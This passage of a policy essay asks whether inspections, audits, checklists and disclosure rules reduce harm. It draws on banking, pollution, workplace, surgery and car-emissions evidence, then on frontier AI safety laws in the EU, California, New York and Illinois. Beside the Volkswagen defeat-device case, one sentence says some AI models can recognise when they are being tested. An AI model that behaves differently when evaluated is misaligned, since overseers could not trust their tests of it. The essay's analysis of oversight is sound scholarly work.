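The Basel III agreement combines both approaches. Banks can still use internal models, but they also face a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. An output floor agreed in 2017 prevents banks from using models to reduce their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give.

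Suppose that the bank with €100 million of loans has no other assets, that the loans' standard weight is 100%, and that the same capital counts towards every requirement. The leverage ratio would require €3 million, so it would matter only if the bank's own estimate implied a weight below 37.5%. The output floor would require €5.8 million. Reducing the estimate from 50% to 40% would then not reduce the capital the bank needs, so it would have no reason to do it. But the bank would also need €5.8 million if the loans really were that safe, which restores some of the incentive to prefer risky borrowers that Basel II tried to remove.

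Governments have adopted this compromise unevenly. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. It stands at 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer. Britain plans to start in January 2027. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act already prevents large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. American regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks in late 2025, partly because they thought it discouraged safe activities such as holding government bonds. On March 19, 2026, they proposed changes to the capital rules for banks of all sizes, according to a post on a Columbia Law School blog.

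### Better accounts after Sarbanes-Oxley

Another set of financial rules has a better record, even though it relies heavily on documents. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. For example, a control might stop the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls, although the company pays the auditor.

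In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but research had not firmly established that the act was the cause. The act's costs were substantial, especially for small companies, but fell over time. They could not say whether the act was worth its cost.

Section 404's size threshold helps show what the rule caused, because companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies near this threshold and found that those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively. They also paid much more for audits, and compliance reduced the market value of small companies on balance. The rule therefore seems to have improved the accounts but may have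 cost these companies more than it was worth. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) also found that some companies avoided growing past the threshold, for example by investing less or paying more cash to shareholders.

Later research on exempt companies is more favourable to the audits. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies without an auditor's test saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to fix weak controls. Companies with weak controls may have had other problems that also reduced their earnings, so the estimate of lost earnings is much less certain.

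American banks had faced a similar rule since the early 1990s, when Congress required those with more than $500 million in assets to report on their internal controls. Altamuro and Beatty (2010) compared them with smaller banks that were exempt. At the banks that had to comply, the money set aside for bad loans became a better guide to later losses, and current earnings a better guide to future earnings. Unlike Basel II, the control rule didn't directly reward a bank for reporting lower risk, and documentation seems to have made banks' reports about their loans more accurate.

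Some companies still comply only on paper. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that most had not reported the weakness at the time.

This evidence also applies only partly to safety. Section 404 is meant to produce accurate accounts, so better records are much of its benefit. But a factory can keep accurate records while its exits are locked, and a bank can have good accounting controls while taking enormous risks. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, judged the bank's controls over financial reporting effective as of November 30, 2007, less than ten months before Lehman collapsed.

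## When do inspections, audits and checklists reduce harm?

Lehman Brothers hired and paid the auditor that approved its controls, as companies normally do. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did the same with the people who measured their pollution. In 2009, the state's pollution regulator and four economists began an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the factories. The economists also measured the pollution itself to see whether more honest reports led to cleaner air and water.

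### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples from the boiler chimney and the wastewater outlet, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

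In practice, plants could shop around for a favourable report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required samples. The Board considered the reports useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed up on them.

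The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor's readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them without warning the plant |
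| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the usual system, without telling the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75 to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

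The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so better incentives, rather than different auditors, seem to explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

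A separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audit. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% reduction. (J-PAL is a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

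The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Only these plants had reason to fear an honest audit, because the Board was unlikely to punish small violations severely. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the Board's responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off its power. When its pollution was more than ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

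The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false readings, because a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. They tested all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors or plants they check.

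The usual system is a clear case of paper compliance, but the experiment can't show crowding out, because every plant in it had to submit an audit. A false audit is most dangerous when somebody relies on it, and the Board didn't rely on these. It had inspected nearly four-fifths of the plants itself in the year before the study. The old audits probably wasted money more than they added pollution.

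The reform may also have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat adopted parts of the reform in 2015, and software now assigns auditors to plants at random. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The experiment has become a precedent for proposals to change who pays AI companies' auditors.

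### Random inspections in California

A government inspector doesn't need to please the firm to get paid. But inspectors' effect on safety is hard to measure, because they often visit after an accident or complaint. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often have fewer injuries the next year even if no inspector comes. For reasons like this, *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

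California's workplace safety agency also picks some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The sample is fairly small for measuring injuries, so the true reduction in injuries could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

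Inspected firms might also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. This would most likely affect minor injuries, because serious ones such as amputations are difficult to hide. But minor injuries lead to small claims, so hiding them would not reduce compensation costs by anything like 26%. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A more serious limitation is that the study covered only single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary (2012). A large company with a compliance department might respond differently.

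All 818 workplaces had to follow the same safety rules, so the study shows the effect of adding inspections to rules. It doesn't show how many injuries there would have been without the rules. It suggests that some firms weren't doing everything the rules required until they were inspected. An inspection doesn't guarantee safety, since inspectors also visited the factory in Karachi. But inspectors in California work for an agency that can fine the employer, and they normally arrive unannounced, so a firm can't put out fire extinguishers just for the day.

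### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

Planning laws like the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act require plants to write a plan but generally don't require them to carry it out, so these laws look especially easy to satisfy with paperwork alone. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in states with and without such laws.

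Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% nationally between 1988 and 1994. Bennear found that they fell nearly 30% more at plants under planning laws. These plants were also more likely to report reducing pollution at the source, for example by changing a process to use less solvent.

The effect seems to have lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law. The first plan probably revealed cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent that the plant didn't need, leaving fewer to make later. Writing the plan may also have become routine. The first explanation is fairly good news because the plant keeps the improvements, but the second would mean that a once-useful rule now produced only paperwork. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether later plans still contained good ideas that plants ignored.

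This evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat or California. States chose whether to pass a planning law, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. Plants also reported their own releases, often from estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether the regulator can verify them. A plant could also appear cleaner by using slightly less of a chemical, so that it no longer had to report it. Bennear therefore tested separately whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals.

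Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with crowding out. If writing plans had taken engineers away from more useful work, releases should have fallen more slowly in the states that required plans.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and takes a few minutes. The operating team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Someone reads the items aloud, and the team confirms, for instance, that it has the right patient and has accounted for all the sponges.

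Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced it and about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Within weeks of the paper's publication, Britain's National Health Service started a national programme to introduce the checklist.

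Ontario later made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
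|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The estimate for deaths is consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, which rules out anything close to a halving of deaths. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 60 deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

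Ontario's figures include many low-risk operations, but that can't explain much of the gap in deaths. About a fifth of the operations were on eyes, and more than 60% of patients went home the same day. Yet among the Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

The staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they collected these figures themselves, often through a nurse in the operating room. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, was sceptical of such numbers, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell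 sharply among patients whose teams fully completed it, but not among those whose teams completed part of it or none.

Teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death, so the Dutch numbers are weaker evidence for using the checklist properly than they look. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, results at the eight hospitals in the original study improved even though staff didn't follow the checklist completely, which led to a debate about whether the checklist or a change in culture caused the improvement.

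The way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer one covering the patient's whole stay. Ontario required no formal team training. Nearly all of its hospitals reported some kind of educational programme, but such programmes can range from weeks of practice to an emailed document.

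The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching, which can make people more careful for a while. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety study are probably unusual too. Urbach and colleagues add that thousands of hospitals have adopted the checklist, so some will improve by chance, and those are more likely to publish their results.

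Ontario's study also lacked a control group, and it identified complications from administrative records, which miss some of them. Several people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. They had a stake in the outcome, but they were right that one disappointing study shouldn't settle the question. A year later, Haugen and colleagues (2015) published a trial that introduced the checklist in random order across surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

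Most plausibly, the checklist helps when team members use it to talk to one another, but the first study overstated the benefit. Ontario's mandate probably got hospitals to report completed checklists without always getting teams to talk. The data can't confirm this last point because nobody recorded what the teams did in the operating room.

A few outcomes got worse in Ontario after hospitals adopted the checklist, but the checklist may not have been the cause. Blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of patients, and complications became more common among patients who went home the same day, while unplanned second operations became less common. Urbach and colleagues tested many outcomes, some of which will get worse by chance, and staff may have diagnosed more clots because they were looking for them. Because surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, the checklist could have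 done slightly more harm than the raw figures suggest, but those figures make a large increase in deaths unlikely.

### Cars that pass in the laboratory

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves on a test treadmill. It ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

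The official tests had missed this for years because the cars really did pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. (Some AI models can also recognise when somebody is testing them, though nobody has to program them to do it.)

Volkswagen's software was illegal, but carmakers also had many legal ways to improve their laboratory results. European fuel consumption tests took place on a treadmill, with a fixed sequence of speeds and accelerations that every manufacturer knew. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how the rules were loose enough for manufacturers to submit specially prepared cars, with optional equipment and side mirrors removed, gaps in the bodywork taped over and tyres over-inflated. Independent laboratories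 ran the tests, but the carmakers funded them.

Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on the fuel test results. The European Union then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as calculated from the tests, and many countries began to base car taxes on the same figures. Carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged.

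To find out how much fuel the cars really used, Reynaert and Sallee analysed 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Most drove company cars and paid with a card that recorded the fuel, while the driver typed in the distance on the odometer. For each car, they calculated

gap = (fuel used on the road − laboratory figure) / laboratory figure

The average gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the sample and almost 55% for cars released in 2014. With a gap of 55%, a car that officially needs 4 litres per 100 kilometres burns 6.2. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel consumption since the policy began was false.

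Driver behavior probably doesn't explain the increase. People with company cars may drive wastefully because their employer pays for the fuel, but this would have been true in 2004 as well. The gap still rose by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on the adjustments for factors such as the car's model, age and distance driven. It rose at every large manufacturer. However, the policy affected all of them at about the same time, so there was no unregulated carmaker to compare them with, and the evidence that the policy caused the increase is mainly its timing.

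Average fuel use on the road did fall, from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014. The rule seems to have produced some real savings along with a good deal of compliance only on paper. Carmakers would probably have saved more fuel if the test had been harder to game, but a smaller improvement isn't crowding out.

Gaming could also increase emissions because buyers who believe that a car uses little fuel may be more willing to buy one, or may choose a larger one. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that gaming leaves buyers better off on balance, because carmakers avoid paying for real improvements and pass on some of the saving as lower prices. The extra emissions contribute to climate change, and lower car prices don't compensate the people it harms. This helps explain why manufacturers and their customers had little reason to demand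 a better test.

Volkswagen's case is similar. False certification could have done real damage, because the company advertised its diesels as clean and some Americans may have bought one instead of a petrol car that would have polluted less. But without a limit on nitrogen oxides, any carmaker could have sold diesels with no emissions controls. Although the rule failed badly for Volkswagen's cars, it probably still left the air cleaner than having no rule.

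Europe introduced a more demanding laboratory test in 2017 and began testing nitrogen oxides on the road. It also made manufacturers install meters that record the fuel new cars use. Data from cars registered in 2021 showed petrol and diesel cars emitting about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because the test assumed people would charge them much more often than they do.

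### What the successful checks had in common

| | Who pays the checker? | Can the firm predict the test? | Does anyone independent measure the outcome? | Do staff use the tool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual audits | The plant | Yes | The regulator, in its own inspections | Little sign of it | Widespread false readings |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | A central fund | The audit, but not the repeat reading | Yes | The dirtiest plants responded to it | Less pollution |
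| California inspections | The state | No | Partly, through injury claims | Does not apply | 9% fewer injuries |
| Planning laws | The plant does its own planning | Yes | No | Apparently, for some years | Larger falls in reported releases |
| Checklist, eight hospitals | The research project | Yes | Yes, by researchers | Often, though not fully | Far fewer deaths, but no control group |
| Checklist, Ontario | The hospital checks itself | Yes | Yes for deaths, but the mandate tracked only use | Unclear | Little or no change |
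| European fuel tests | The carmaker | Yes | Not at first | Does not apply | About a third of the improvement was real |
| Volkswagen diesels | The carmaker | Yes | Only when researchers tested them on the road | Does not apply | Pollution far above the limit |

Eight cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since several tend to occur together. Independent payment seems to help, but plants wrote their own plans under the planning laws and still cut their reported releases. Predictability undermined the car tests, because a carmaker could tape up the bodywork for the test and then sell the car without the tape. The surgical checklist is completely predictable, but this does no harm, because counting the sponges protects the patient even when the team expects to do it. A firm should be able to prepare for a check only if the preparation makes people safer.

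None of these studies demonstrates crowding out. The usual audits in Gujarat and Volkswagen's diesels show paper compliance, and the European fuel tests show both paper compliance and some real improvement. Ontario's checklist may be another case of paper compliance, although it's also possible that it had a modest benefit. The reformed audits, the California inspections and probably the planning laws reduced harm.

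Some of the studies could not have detected crowding out because they had no cases without the rules for comparison. All the plants in Gujarat had audits, all the workplaces in California had safety rules, and all the carmakers Reynaert and Sallee studied were regulated. Bennear and the checklist researchers did observe outcomes without the requirement, and they found no convincing evidence that adding it made things worse. But the checklist studies mostly measured the first few months, so they would have missed any harm that developed as staff slowly came to rely on the checklist.

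## What do AI safety laws require, and which duties can be met on paper?

The laws that now cover the most capable AI models rely mainly on planning and disclosure, as the American laws on toxic chemicals did. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train these models, and usually require a safety framework. This is the developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

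### Europe and three American states

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

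The act leaves most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance with the act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a framework, send the Commission a risk report on each model, usually bring in outside evaluators, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

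California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. It must follow this framework, review it every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

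New York's law is now very similar to California's. The governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that much of the new text came from California's law. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives enforcement to the attorney general and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

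Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual audits. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois dates and penalties in the table below come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | Models covered | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
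| EU | Over 10²⁵ calculations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Over 10²⁶ | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

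All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe, but California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. A lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, and one mistake could involve several violations. But delaying a release by a week could easily cost more than $1 million. Like the Haifa parents, a developer might conclude from the published fine that breaking the rule costs little.

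The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The voluntary accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks little beyond bad publicity and the administration's displeasure.

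### Which duties could a firm satisfy on paper?

| Duty | Where it applies | What proves compliance | Who checks | Could a firm comply with no change in risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or submit a document | EU and all three states | The document | The Commission or a state attorney general, and the public if the document is public | Yes |
| Follow its own document | All three states, and signatories of the EU code | Internal records | The same officials, and an auditor in Illinois | Yes, if the document describes what the firm already does |
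| Run tests | EU. In the states, only tests that the firm's framework promises | Test reports | The Commission, which can run its own tests | Yes, if the results never affect a decision |
| Report incidents | EU and all three states | A report sent on time | The agency that receives it, perhaps with help from whistleblowers | Yes, although other people may learn from the report |
| Admit an auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | An audit report | The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency | Yes, if the firm's framework demands little |
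| Reduce risk to a stated level | Nowhere exactly. The EU requires mitigation without giving a number | Evidence about the risk itself | The Commission | No, if somebody can measure the risk |

"Yes" in the last column means paper compliance is possible, not that it is likely. A developer that has to describe its cybersecurity may notice a gap and fix it, as plants seem to have found cheap ways to cut pollution when they wrote their first plans. Testing is even more likely to lead to fixes, because engineers may find it hard to ignore a bad result. But the laws don't guarantee these fixes, and an official who sees only the documents can't tell whether they were made.

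The last row is nearly empty because lawmakers have repeatedly rejected or removed duties of this kind. New York dropped its ban, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for reluctance, since nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. If a law required developers to keep that probability below one in a million, for example, they would probably respond by writing a document claiming that they had.

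All three states therefore rely heavily on requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. This can restrain them. A developer whose framework promises two weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it allows only two days, even if the model turns out to be harmless. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that invented its test results would be breaking the law, but the auditors in Gujarat also broke the law by inventing readings, and they did so for years because nobody checked.

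An AI developer's own employees are the people most likely to notice if it makes a false statement. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But legislators removed contractors from the protection against punishment, so it doesn't cover an outside tester who sees the same problem.

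The Illinois audit might catch more. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and must explain every way the developer fell short. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. However, the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law and had adequate controls to ensure compliance, so an excellent auditor could correctly certify that a company follows a framework that permits dangerous releases. The developer also hires and pays the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the payment can't depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can presumably still choose a different auditor for the next.

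### When the firm writes its own standard

The state laws require a developer to comply with its own framework but let it decide what the framework promises. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside testers. A developer could apparently satisfy this by writing that it uses them when it considers them helpful, even if it never uses any. New York requires a description "in detail", which makes such an answer harder to defend, but it doesn't set a minimum for outside testing either.

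Vague promises are legally safer for a company than specific ones. If its framework commits it to 200 hours of expert testing, an official can count the hours, but a commitment to "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to enforce. A company that promises more therefore has more ways to break the law. It can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to approve the justification.

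This could cause crowding out, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose a developer is thinking of promising to delay any model that fails a certain test. The promise would earn it $12 million worth of goodwill from customers and staff. The model has a 10% chance of failing, and the delay would then cost $100 million. Breaking the promise would cost a careful developer $150 million in lost reputation, so it would keep its word. A less careful developer would lose only $50 million, so it would release the model anyway.

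Now suppose a law makes the promise enforceable. Any developer that makes the promise must spend $3 million on lawyers and records, and pays a $1 million fine if it breaks the promise.

| | Careful developer | Less careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill from the promise | $12 million | $12 million |
| Expected cost of promising, without the law | 10% × $100 million = $10 million | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |
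| Expected cost of promising, with the law | $10 million + $3 million = $13 million | 10% × $51 million + $3 million = $8.1 million |
| Does it promise under the law? | No | Yes |
| Chance that it releases a model that failed the test | Rises from 0 to 10% | Stays at 10% |

In this example, the law removes the only useful promise. The small fine doesn't change the less careful developer's behaviour, while the legal costs discourage the careful one from making a promise. A careful developer may still delay the model without the promise, because it fears lawsuits or its managers want to, in which case the framework gets worse but the risk stays the same.

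The result also depends on the goodwill from a promise staying at $12 million. The law may increase that goodwill, because people have more reason to believe a promise that a court can enforce. If it rises above $13 million, the careful developer promises after all. The developer might also keep an existing promise because publicly withdrawing it would look bad.

A law can avoid the problem by requiring developers to make the promise. Neither developer could then drop it, although the less careful one would still break it unless the fine exceeded $50 million. European law comes closer to such a requirement than the state laws do, because the Commission can object to a weak framework and impose much larger fines. But developers that sign the code still choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk, at least at first, and the Commission would need a lot of expertise to show that they had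 chosen badly.

California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were giving the public enough information. A legal duty risks crowding out safety mainly at the developers that were already doing the most, but even a weak duty is probably an improvement for the others.

### Does compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

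The California and New York laws both state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue over a violation of the act itself, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A developer could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the victim could cite any part of the framework that the developer had ignored.

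An early version of another Californian law, SB 813, went much further. In 2025, it would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. The version the governor signed on September 9, 2026 instead has a state agency designate qualified auditors, whom developers can choose to hire. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is close to how American law usually treats compliance, so most of the threat of liability remains. A favourable audit could still reduce that threat somewhat if juries give it a lot of weight.

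The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, SB 3444, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, came much closer to offering a complete compliance defence. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. This protection would cover negligence, but not harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. The bill is separate from SB 315, which Illinois enacted.

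The protocol under SB 3444 could be undemanding. It had to contain a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests and thresholds, and examples of what the developer "may" do when a model reached a threshold. A developer could therefore have earned immunity by keeping promises it had deliberately made easy to keep. As with any compliance defence, the danger would be greatest for harms the developer could afford to pay for.

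Texas has a narrower defence, which may encourage developers to look for problems. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from state penalties if the company discovers its own violation in certain ways, including adversarial testing. The defence doesn't block private lawsuits under other laws. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a rule did the opposite and discouraged a firm from studying its hazards. The Texas defence could, however, let a company off too lightly.

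Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, has the clearest liability shield of the federal proposals. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make with AI tools, if the developer publishes certain documents about the model. The shield wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. It is a true compliance defence, but aimed more at errors in professional work than at catastrophes.

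Most of the recent federal debate has been about preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal one. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write the three states' requirements into federal law and preempt the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also closely follows the state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it harmful on balance.

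Preemption could act as a compliance defence even if the statute never mentions one, as it already does for many medical devices. Whether an AI statute did this would depend on whether it preempted ordinary negligence law or only state laws about AI. A federal law that copied California's duties but left out its protection of other remedies could weaken developers' safety incentives while requiring the same paperwork.

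### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

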